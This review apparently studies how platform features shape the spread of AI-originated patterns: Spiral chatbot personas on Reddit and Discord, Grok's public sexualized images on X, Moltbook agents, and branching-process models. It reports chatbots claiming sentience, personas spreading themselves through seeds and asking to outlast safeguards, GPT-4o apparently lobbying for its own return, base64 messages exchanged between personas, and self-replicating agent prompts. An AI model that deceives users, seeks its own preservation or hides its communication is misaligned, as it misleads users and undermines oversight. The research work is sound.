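# How platform design shapes the spread of AI-originated behavioral patterns

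## AI-originated patterns and the platform features that carry them

An AI-originated pattern is a recurring form of text, image or action that first appears in an AI model's output and that people or other models then copy. It may die out within days, persist in a small group, or spread to many people. What happens depends partly on the pattern itself and may also depend on the design of the online platforms where people and AI systems come across it.

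An AI-originated pattern can be a persona, a stock phrase or a routine. A persona is the character that a model plays in a conversation. Adele Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts for the post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and gave the name Spiral personas to a family of mystical chatbot characters that spread among users in 2025. An example of a stock phrase is "delve", an old word that early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that podcast speakers began to use it more after the chatbot's release. In this case, the pattern that came from the model is the word's frequent use. An example of a routine comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one post recommended that an agent write a three-line note before its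 software condenses its working text, so that it does not lose its place. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) reprints the post. The advice becomes an AI-originated pattern in the full sense once other agents adopt it.

### How models and agents produce text

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's context is the text it is given, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any accompanying documents or instructions. Apart from chance in picking tokens, the reply depends only on the context and the model's parameters, which are the numbers set in training.

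Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* that developers usually pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, then adjust it further, often with human ratings of its answers. A user can then steer the model through the wording of a prompt without changing any parameters. This is why a short text passed from one person to another can produce much the same behavior in a different chat. To explain such cases, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. In their account, the other characters remain available, and cues in the context can bring them out. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is.

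A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places at the start of the context to set the model's role, tone and rules. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it take actions, such as posting or running code, over many steps. Agents usually start each session with a fresh context, so many keep a memory file, a text file they write and later reread. A platform may also supply an instruction file, which agents fetch and follow.

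Instructions, tool descriptions and stored files take up most of the context of an agent on a social platform. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the context of a representative Moltbook agent and counted about 25,300 tokens before any post by another agent. The system prompt took up about 9,600 tokens, descriptions of the agent's tools another 8,000, and files holding its identity, memory and settings about 3,400. A 200-token post therefore made up less than 0.8 percent of the context. Posts that the agent only browsed were lost at the end of the session unless it wrote something down, while the platform's instruction file, which included advice such as to upvote generously, was loaded again every 30 minutes to four hours. Token counts are a crude measure of influence, since a ten-word question can determine the subject of a long answer. Still, the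 measurement shows that a platform can influence an agent in two separate ways, through the posts it delivers and through the instructions it repeats.

### Copying and independent appearance

The same pattern can turn up in many places through copying, where one host (a person, a chat or an agent) takes it from another. It can also turn up through independent appearance, where hosts produce it separately because they run the same model or models with similar training. The two can look exactly alike from the outside, so finding a pattern in many places does not show that it spread from one to the next.

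Similar patterns can appear independently in many models. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver, although no model had seen another's answers. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest that developers draw on shared data or that text generated by some models has entered the training data of others.

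Researchers dispute how strong the general effect is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found the river metaphor in 80.5 percent of 750 answers, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also object to how Jiang and colleagues measured convergence, which was to count answers as convergent when a numerical similarity score passed 0.8. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, simply because they answered the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 open-weight models with people. In every one of the 13 languages except Basque, answers from different models resembled each other more than answers from different people did, with an average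 similarity of 0.750 against 0.657. The study had only about three human answers per prompt, so its evidence about people is limited. It still supports the claim that models converge more than people do, though the amount varies with the topic and the measure.

Training can also introduce a new habit into millions of conversations at once. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the rise to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the scoring of answers had favored metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin." An observer who saw only users' screenshots could easily have thought the word was spreading from person to person.

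Copying is harder to prove. A word may become more common in written text because people paste in a model's output, so Yakura and colleagues studied unscripted speech in podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they estimated how often speakers would have used it if ChatGPT had never been released, using a weighted mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before the release. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44 percent more than estimated 13 to 18 months after the release, but later used it 15 percent less than estimated. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, for things in the pictures. When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent.

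The experiment shows that people copy words from a chatbot, but not how much of these words' rise in podcasts came from such copying, since a speaker may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or another podcast. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a moderate overall rise in 20 such words across 22 million words of podcast speech, but leaves open whether exposure to AI caused it. How much spreads by each route matters for platform design, because a social platform can influence what its users pick up from each other but has little influence over what they pick up alone with a chatbot.

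Both processes may be at work in one pattern. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Spiral personas, compares them to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then convert their neighbors. An experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the spontaneous part of that comparison. The researchers bred prompts that get agents to pass an idea on, and found that talk of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes kept emerging, largely regardless of the idea. Two users' chatbots could therefore both talk about resonance even if the users had never been in contact, directly or indirectly.

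Members of a group may also be alike because similar agents tend to join the same groups. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that agents in many specialized Moltbook communities grew more similar over the months while long-standing members hardly changed. Newcomers were already similar when they arrived, and those that fitted in stayed longer. The paper cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally cannot separate this kind of sorting from influence. A pattern may also have begun with a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that human operators write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. Li (2026) concluded from the timing of posts that humans overwhelmingly drove the platform's most famous stories, in which agents founded religions and declared hostility to humanity.

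Hiding or removing one post can prevent later cases if a pattern spreads by copying. When a pattern appears independently, removing posts doesn't address its source, so the developer has to correct it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

### Platform features and transmission routes

An affordance is an action that a platform's design makes possible, easy, or hard for its users. Four platform features, each with its own affordances, matter most for AI-originated patterns.

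Threading places each reply under the message it answers, so conversations branch. A reader may therefore see a pattern next to an objection, or deep in a branch where everyone repeats it. When an agent replies in a thread, the earlier messages may also become part of its context.

A private space is a server, group or chat that only members can see, such as a closed Discord server. Fewer people see a pattern there, but they may see it daily from the same few enthusiasts. Outsiders can't object to the pattern or count how often it appears.

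A platform's ranking determines which posts each user or agent sees first, and so affects who sees a pattern and how often. Where ranking relies on votes, a few early upvotes can bring a much larger audience.

Moderation means removing, restricting or labeling content or accounts, whether staff, volunteers or software do it. It most directly affects how long a pattern stays visible. It may also lead users to move elsewhere, which would change who they interact with.

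A platform feature matters to the spread of a behavioral pattern if it changes the number of new adopters that each adopter produces, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. Some features have little effect even when they are available. Moltbook has topic communities, comment threads and votes, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 percent of comments there were independent responses rather than threaded dialogue. Moltbook did moderate actively, deleting 57,093 posts in about a week in February 2026, most of them cryptocurrency spam.

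A transmission route is the path by which a pattern reaches a new host. *Persona Parasitology* distinguishes four:

- private conversation, in which a user keeps returning to the same persona;
- public posting, in which a user puts the pattern before others, for instance as a seed, a short prompt meant to call up the persona in someone else's chatbot;
- training data, when text that a persona helped to produce goes into the making of a later model;
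- agent to agent, when models exchange text with no person in between.

Social platforms have the most control over public posting, where ranking and moderation apply directly. They have almost none over a private conversation with a chatbot, unless the user brings the result back to the platform. A post can still enter a training set long after readers have forgotten it. On an agent network, the platform may control nearly the whole channel, including the instruction file.

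### Why AI safety researchers study these patterns

A single mention of a goblin in one answer is harmless, and in OpenAI's account the habit became noticeable only through repetition. The same would be true of a more harmful habit, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Testers who examine conversations one at a time could pass each of them and miss the effect of a platform showing the most striking ones to a large audience.

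The patterns may also return to the models. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained the goblins, and similar answers then served as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. That loop ran inside one company, but a wider one could run through public posts. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others, who increased the share of pre-training text that describes AI systems behaving badly and obtained an assistant that behaved worse; descriptions of good behavior had the opposite effect. Posts about sinister or suffering chatbots are descriptions of this sort, but the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary training set contains enough of them to matter, because the researchers raised the proportion on purpose.

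Agents that work together raise a more immediate concern. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that only a few agents in a team may have contact with the outside world, so an idea must be copied from agent to agent to reach those with greater powers. A self-replicating fault could therefore have far greater consequences than the same fault in a single chatbot. They call the present risk real but limited. In their tests, harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission. Transmission also depended on which agents could reach which others, which platform designers decide.

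### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole path from a model's output to a platform-wide pattern. The available evidence is of these kinds:

- Case reports show that a pattern exists and how people describe passing it on, but not how common it is, because investigators find the most visible cases.
- Theoretical models show what follows from assumptions about contact and adoption. They cannot show that the assumptions hold on a given platform.
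- Measurements of human platforms show how much AI-generated content circulates and how far it travels, but seldom whether one user copied it from another.
- Observations of agent networks can cover millions of public posts, though not the private files in which operators tell their agents what to do.
- Natural experiments, such as the release of ChatGPT, let researchers compare behavior before and after a change that they did not arrange; something else may have changed at the same time.
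- Randomized experiments on people can show that a feature causes an effect, usually over a short period and in a simplified setting.
- Experiments on agent networks let researchers vary one connection or rule at a time, but the results may not carry over to other models or prompts.
- Experiments on trained models show what a body of text does to later behavior, not how much of that text reaches the training sets of commercial models.

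## Case reports from Reddit, Discord and X

The best-known case report of an AI-originated pattern is Adele Lopez's account of Spiral personas, published in September 2025. Lopez, a software engineer, began by looking for people who had become delusional during long conversations with chatbots. Few of the people she found were psychotic. Most were posting on behalf of a chatbot persona that claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals and recursion. A few months later, thousands of users on X asked the platform's built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualize photographs of other people, and Grok posted the results publicly. Reddit's design mostly affected where the pattern could survive, while X's design exposed people to the pattern when they had not looked for it.

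### How Lopez collected her cases

Lopez read through public accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded cases by hand. She used no AI in the search because a model might tamper with the results. In comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all, with little confidence in that range. She had worked through about half of a directory of related subreddits and had noticed similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn.

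Lopez's method helped her find a pattern that few people had described, but it was a poor way to measure the pattern because she searched where she expected to find cases. She also had few full transcripts, so she usually couldn't tell how much prompting had gone on before a persona appeared. One reader asked for a table of dates, anonymized users and subreddits so that others could check her timeline. Another objected to her claim that most cases were harmful. Lopez conceded that she might have overstated this, and she revised the post.

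Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a trickle after that, and then a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of the cases seemed to involve GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that had been available since May 2024, so its release alone can't explain the timing. OpenAI updated the model on March 27, gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats on April 10, and released a notoriously flattering version in late April. Lopez thinks the March update is the likeliest cause because the rise came before the other two changes, though users often credited the memory feature. Nothing in her account suggests that Reddit changed in those weeks, so its design may explain where the personas spread but probably doesn't explain why cases rose when they did.

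### From a private chat to AI-written posts

Lopez describes a typical case month by month. She warns that the timing varied a lot and that she chose the order partly to make the story easier to follow.

- **April, the awakening.** A user, sometimes with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports that ChatGPT has "awakened" or that an entity has emerged in it. Lopez guessed that around 30 percent of the accounts were new.
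- **May, the pair.** The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a short preamble and a long manifesto in the persona's voice. Members of these communities call the human and the persona a "dyad." The user's earlier interests fade from the account, and the two sign posts jointly.
- **June, the project.** The user starts to spread prompts, found a subreddit or Discord server, build a website, publish manifestos or campaign for AI rights.
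- **July, AI-written posting.** The user no longer writes or signs the messages, and the chatbot produces almost every comment.

Seeds were one of two kinds of stored text that helped the personas move between chats. A seed is a prompt, usually a paragraph or two long, meant to call up such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona with the right sort of style. She didn't report how often GPT-5 produces one without a seed, so her trial shows that seeds can work but not how much they increase the chance of getting a persona.

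A "spore" is a longer record that defines a particular persona, so that a user can restore the persona in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Users shared guides that people without technical skills could follow to make spores. Most kept their spores to themselves, though some published them widely. Seeds depend on public posting because they have to reach strangers to have any effect, but a user can keep a spore in their notes for months, where no platform's moderators can reach it.

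Something much like a spore also appears in private chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into many conversations and kept revising it. Because the chatbot supplied the text, this user didn't need to get it from a forum.

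It is unclear how many Spiral personas began with a seed. In the few transcripts Lopez had in 2025, users had often started from one. But in *Parasitic AI*, a second account she published with the nonprofit CivAI in March 2026, she wrote that the behavior usually seemed to appear spontaneously. If so, a platform that removed every seed would still have seen many of the same cases.

### Cross-posting, removals and new communities

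A Reddit user can put the same post in many subreddits, each with its own moderators and rules. Owners of Spiral personas did this often, putting their introductory posts in a number of subreddits about AI consciousness. By the summer they were posting more often and across a much wider range of forums. Cross-posting took almost no effort and gave each persona several chances to find an audience.

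Moderators of general subreddits removed these posts fairly quickly. Lopez was struck by how little this deterred the users, and she writes that removals often led them to found their own subreddits. This is her reading of the accounts she followed, and she doesn't say how many new subreddits came after a removal. Studies of bans on human communities offer better tests of displacement.

In a comment, Lopez described the new subreddits as having about ten subscribers each, with posts that received zero or one upvote. The founder was usually the only person who posted, apart from visitors promoting their own AI subreddits, and people rarely wrote about anyone else's AI. A pattern can persist in a forum like this because no moderator removes the posts and nobody argues with them, but it is unlikely to attract many newcomers there. Removal from the large subreddits may therefore have reduced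 the pattern's audience while leaving its most committed users where they met no objections. No one knows how the same posts would have fared if moderators had left them up in the large subreddits, where other readers could have downvoted or mocked them.

Lopez cited the small audiences as a reason to think that the spiral themes might arise independently rather than spread by copying. She also noticed that some users were upset that others had apparently stolen the insights their own chatbot had given them. One would expect this if a single model was giving many people the same ideas, though a user may also have read a post and forgotten it. Much of the dispute over the parasite theory of these personas is about whether they spread by copying or arise independently.

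Threaded replies also let users pass messages between their chatbots. One user would paste a stranger's comment into a chatbot and post the answer underneath, and the stranger would do the same in return. Threading kept the messages in order, so each user could see which one to copy next, and some exchanges grew very long. The personas mostly declared and affirmed each other's self-awareness. In one thread the messages changed to base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and Lopez thinks the users probably no longer knew what they were posting. The decoded messages included a pledge of nonviolence and a publicity schedule of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on Medium. She doesn't report that anyone followed the schedule.

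A person still had to relay each of these messages manually. One Reddit user joked that people had become "copy and paste bots." This made the chain slower than an exchange between agents that can post for themselves, and more fragile, because it stopped whenever either person lost interest.

Much less is known about Discord. According to Lopez, users founded Discord servers, like subreddits, to promote the ideas, share seeds and spores, and host conversations between personas. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, which summarizes a Rolling Stone report, also places the groups on Discord and Reddit. It adds that Lopez rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems were not acting in a coordinated way and people were organizing themselves around them. Neither account gives the number or size of the servers or describes what members saw there from day to day.

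### The 30 percent figure

In the CivAI article, Lopez said about 30 percent of cases led to a project, which she called high considering the effort involved. She doesn't say how many cases she counted or what qualified as a project. If she was still using the 115 cases from September 2025, 30 percent would be about 35 people, but she may have recorded more cases by then. In her original post, she had called the project stage "a very consistent development," which is hard to reconcile with it occurring in a minority of cases.

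The way she found cases probably also raises the figure. People who start a subreddit or publish a manifesto are easier to find than people who talk to a persona every evening and never mention it online. The 30 percent is best treated as a rough share of publicly visible cases. The share who started a project is likely lower among everyone who has had such a persona.

### The withdrawal, return and final removal of GPT-4o

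On August 7, 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people in the Spiral communities reacted as though a friend or lover had died. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says it had received clear feedback from people who needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably from August on. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting Spiral material. This fits her view that GPT-4o had produced most of the personas, but it is weak evidence. People often lose interest in things online, and she had no comparison group to show how many would have stopped anyway. GPT-4o was also unavailable for only a few days, and paying users could still use it for most of the following six months.

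The campaign to save GPT-4o spread more visibly than the personas had. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said the model had clearly written many of the private messages asking for its return. But most of the campaign probably had little to do with Spiral personas. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o and finds that roughly 13 percent expressed practical dependence on the model, such as work routines built around it. In a larger collection, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counts 6,262 posts as collective action, or 10.9 percent of those the researchers could classify. The hashtag gave scattered users a way to find each other, which the tiny subreddits had not.

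OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Based on the figure of 190 million daily users in Lopez's post, that would be about 190,000 people, far more than her highest estimate of Spiral cases. Business customers could keep using the model in custom chatbots until April 3, and software developers could still access it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users began building their own versions. Anyone who had saved a spore already had a description of the persona to put into the replacement.

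It's hard to tell how the final removal affected Spiral posting. Lopez's second article came out less than three weeks later and gives no separate figure for it. In August 2026, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) still described the spiral as the central image in communities concerned with AI sentience, but its source for this was Lopez's 2025 post.

### Grok's public replies on X

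Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time of the wave. Since March 2025, users have been able to mention Grok's account in a reply and get an answer in the same thread. People were using it to alter pictures long before the wave. *Asking Grok* (2026), which examines 169,137 requests and answers from the first three months, lists image generation as one use and gives harmless examples, such as redrawing a photograph as a cartoon.

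With an ordinary chatbot, an image stays private unless the user shares it. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out that Grok's images on X were public by default. Anyone reading the thread saw the original photograph, the request and the result together. Each successful request therefore showed other users that Grok would comply, and gave them wording they could reuse on other photographs. They needed no special software and did not have to join a group.

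Users also made these requests under other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for an image. In a separate sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in the same week, 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and most of those people appeared to be women. Anyone reading the replies, including the person pictured, could easily come across the resulting image.

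Bouchaud also describes visible requests accumulating under a single post. Someone had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and several other users then replied with abusive requests about the same picture. The sequence looks like copying, though some of those users may already have had the idea.

The most direct evidence that people reused each other's wording comes from *Grok’d*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research organization. Its analysts collected about 1,600 abusive requests from a single hour on January 7. More than half used similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical. But the analysts had to search by keyword, which makes a sample look more uniform than the full set of requests would. Short commands with the same aim also tend to resemble each other even without copying. None of these reports compares threads where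 an earlier request was visible with threads where it was not, which would be a better test.

The wave only partly fits the definition of an AI-originated pattern, because people had the idea of undressing someone in a photograph long before Grok. Grok generated the images, and because they constantly appeared in public, the requests looked normal and easy to imitate.

### How large the wave was

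Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, sexualized women.

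The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that there were about three million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images, 65 percent of which it classed as sexualized. The two totals are compatible because the nonprofit counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and included any picture of a person in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

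Another widely repeated number needs correcting. Indicator reports 6,700 sexually suggestive images in a 24-hour period, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing Bloomberg, reports as many as 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is far closer to the Times estimate, which works out to about 8,300 an hour.

None of these totals shows how many people took up the practice. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, an average of more than two each, and CIR found that a small group of very active accounts was responsible for a substantial share of the abuse. The number of images can grow because more people are making them or because the same people are making more, but only growth in the number of people raises the reproduction number.

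Copying between users is only one possible cause of the surge. Requests to undress people had been increasing throughout December. On December 29, X gave users a new feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and the Times reporters date the surge in interest to that day. A post from an account that large can prompt many people to try something at once, even if none of them would have copied it from an ordinary user's reply. The public replies kept examples in view after Musk's post had moved down people's feeds.

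### What changed after X's restrictions

X first limited image generation to paying users, on January 8 according to the Times and on January 9 according to most other reports. The number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified accounts, which had made 22 percent of the images before the change, made virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, the paywall would have cut the volume by more than three quarters. Subscribers could still make the same requests as before.

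X announced on January 15, according to AI Forensics' timeline, that nobody could use Grok's account to produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from around half in late December to below 10 percent on January 13 and 14. X had therefore probably begun to filter requests before the announcement, unless the paywall had already driven away the users who made most of those requests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

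The restrictions applied to Grok's account on X, but its separate website and app still allowed people to make sexual images, and CIR's analysts could use the website without logging in. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was sexual and often more explicit than anything on X. These findings don't prove that the restrictions caused users to move from X to the website, because journalists had already reported this use of the website on January 7, before the paywall. Some users may have moved, but no one has counted them.

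Even if many did, the change would still have affected how the pattern spread. An image made in private can seriously harm the person in it, especially if someone later shares it, but strangers don't see the request under a photograph and so can't copy it. The restrictions on X could therefore have reduced imitation more than they reduced the total number of such images.

Regulators took much longer to act than X's users had. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12 and was still reporting on its progress in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026).

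### Cases that investigators cannot see

Public posts show only people who chose to post. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues obtained give some idea of what happens in private, whether or not the user later posts about it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs, much more often in longer conversations. Private chats have no votes, threads or moderators, so the chatbot company made the important design choices for these users. However, all 19 participants had reported harm, so their logs can't show how often users meet this kind of persona and close the window.

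Closed Discord servers are even harder to study. Missing them lowers the count of cases and can also make copied patterns look independent. If two people pick up the same seed in a private server and later post similar texts on Reddit, an investigator will see two unconnected accounts and may conclude that the pattern arose twice.

Calculating a reproduction number also requires knowing how many people saw a seed or a Grok request and did nothing, and neither case report contains that figure. When a reader cited a separate guess that AI psychosis affects between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 users, Lopez compared it with her own estimate. With about 800 million ChatGPT users, the lower rate would mean 8,000 people, which falls within her range, but she pointed out that the two estimates count different things. For Grok, X holds view counts that would help. CIR attributed its use of a keyword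 search to restrictions on access to X's data, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexualized images on the platform.

Changes to the models also make before-and-after comparisons difficult. Reddit users change how they write about chatbots whenever a major model comes out. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), the shift in roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's release had a correlation of 0.78 with the shift over the whole period studied. GPT-4o disappeared the same week GPT-5 arrived, so a drop in Spiral posts that August could reflect the loss of one model, the arrival of the other, or users turning to a new subject. To isolate a platform's effect, a researcher would need a platform feature that changed while the model stayed the same. X's paywall came close because it changed who could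 make requests without changing Grok's answers, but within a week X had restricted the answers too.

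## Diffusion models and what they predict about platform features

The simplest mathematical model of how a Spiral seed or a Grok request might spread is the branching process. If each adopter exposes k other people to a pattern, and each of them adopts it with probability p, the reproduction number is

R = k × p.

If each adopter leads to R new ones on average, a single adopter starts a chain whose successive generations average R, R², R³, and so on. When R is below 1, the generations shrink, and the expected total, including the first adopter, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). When R is above 1, the generations grow on average, and the pattern can keep spreading until it runs short of people who haven't encountered it.

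### How platform features change R

In an invented example, each adopter's post reaches 20 people and 4 percent of them copy it. R is then 0.8, and the pattern reaches five adopters on average before it dies out. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | k | p | R | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Ranking doubles each post's audience | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | Possible runaway growth |
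| A sharing cap halves the audience | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Moderators remove posts after three quarters of their views | 15 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| A warning puts off a quarter of those who would have copied | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Moderation lowers k only if it comes early. If a post gets most of its views in the first few hours, removing it the next day hardly changes how many people it reaches. Threading can raise k by showing a pattern to another person's audience, as happened when Grok replied under strangers' photographs. A private space limits k because only its members can see the pattern.

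The design of the action affects p. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) compares 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, from images reshared with one tap to the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, which required people to post a video and nominate others. Cascades grew more slowly when joining took more effort, and people were more likely to join when staying out had worse social consequences. A Grok request took one short reply, whereas using a Spiral seed meant copying a paragraph or two into a separate chatbot, so p should be higher for Grok requests, other things being equal.

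The same change in R has a much larger effect when R is already close to 1. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the expected total from 1.25 adopters to 1.43, but an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from 5 to 10. A new ranking rule could therefore barely affect most patterns but make a few spread much more widely. Even an R above 1 doesn't guarantee growth. If 40 people see each post and each independently has a 4 percent chance of copying it, R is 1.6, but about 35 percent of new patterns still die out by chance, more than half of them because nobody copies the first post.

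Measured values on human platforms are well below 1. Luo, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, followed reposts on the Chinese platform Weibo about a talent show, a self-defense case and a film. The average repost led to 0.18 to 0.25 further reposts. In the longer chains, each generation was 0.57 to 0.75 times the size of the one before. Original posts were reposted much more often than reposts were, so they had to be modeled separately.

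A platform can't raise k for everything, because its users have limited time. In the model of *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013), a meme can take over a user's screen only by displacing another. If no meme is more attractive than the rest, gains and losses balance and each meme has an R of about 1. Luo and colleagues did not find that balance on Weibo, but users' limited time still constrains ranking, so a feed that shows one AI-originated pattern twice as often has to show something else less.

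Estimates of R can also be too high because of how researchers find their cases. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) cites an analysis of email chain letters by Golub and Jackson. They could fit a branching process to the data only after correcting for people being more likely to notice long chains than short ones. The same correction would apply to AI-originated patterns that researchers find through news reports.

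### Broadcasts and person-to-person chains

A pattern can reach a hundred people because they all saw one post, or because it passed from person to person many times. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) distinguish these cases by structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of posts in a cascade, counted in steps along the tree of copies. In a cascade of ten posts where nine people copy the original directly, the tree is a star. Nine of the 45 pairs are one step apart and the other 36 are two steps apart, so the average is 1.8. If each person instead copies the one before, the tree is a chain and the average is 3.67. As the cascade grows, the average for a chain keeps rising, but the average for a star stays below 2.

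Goel and colleagues traced about a billion cascades of links to videos, images, news stories and petitions on Twitter, from July 2011 to June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, and about one in 4,000 reached 100. Even image and video cascades of 10,000 posts or more had a median structural virality below 3, so they grew mostly through a few large broadcasts. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences post them.

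Spread by broadcast and spread through chains call for different measures. If an original post gets m direct copies and each copy leads to R more, the expected total number of adopters is 1 + m/(1 − R). Suppose a feed shows the original to 1,000 people, 4 percent of them copy it, and later copies have an R of 0.4. The total is then about 68. Halving the original's audience reduces this to 34, while halving R reduces it only to 51. If instead nobody has a large audience, and m and R are both 0.8, the total is 5. Halving the original's audience then reduces it to 3, and halving R reduces it to 2.3. A platform should therefore look first at what its feed promotes when a pattern spreads by broadcast, and at sharing limits or added steps when it spreads through chains.

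Large accounts also complicate the rule that a pattern dies out when R is below 1. The rule holds if everyone has a similar audience. For a random network where audiences vary, Goel and colleagues give the threshold for R as 1/(1 + (σ/k)²), where k is the average number of contacts and σ is the standard deviation of that number. If σ equals k, the threshold is only 0.5. This is because a chain that would otherwise end can reach someone with a huge following, who restarts it. Goel and colleagues' best-fitting simulation of Twitter had an R of about 0.5 and accounts with up to a million followers. It reproduced the frequency of popular cascades without any pattern having an R above 1, but it did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes.

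Researchers have sometimes tried to tell kinds of content apart by the shape of their cascades. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reexamined a well-known finding that false news on Twitter spreads deeper and more broadly than true news. When they compared only cascades of the same size, the structural differences between true and false news disappeared, though those between images, videos, news and petitions remained. False stories had formed larger cascades, which tend to be deeper and broader.

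Juul explains in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that, in two standard models of simple spread through a fully mixed population, a higher reproduction number (R) makes large cascades more likely but doesn't change the relative probabilities of different shapes among cascades of the same size. Two groups of cascades whose shapes match at each size could therefore differ only in R. To find out whether AI-generated posts spread in a different way from human ones, researchers need to match cascades by size first.

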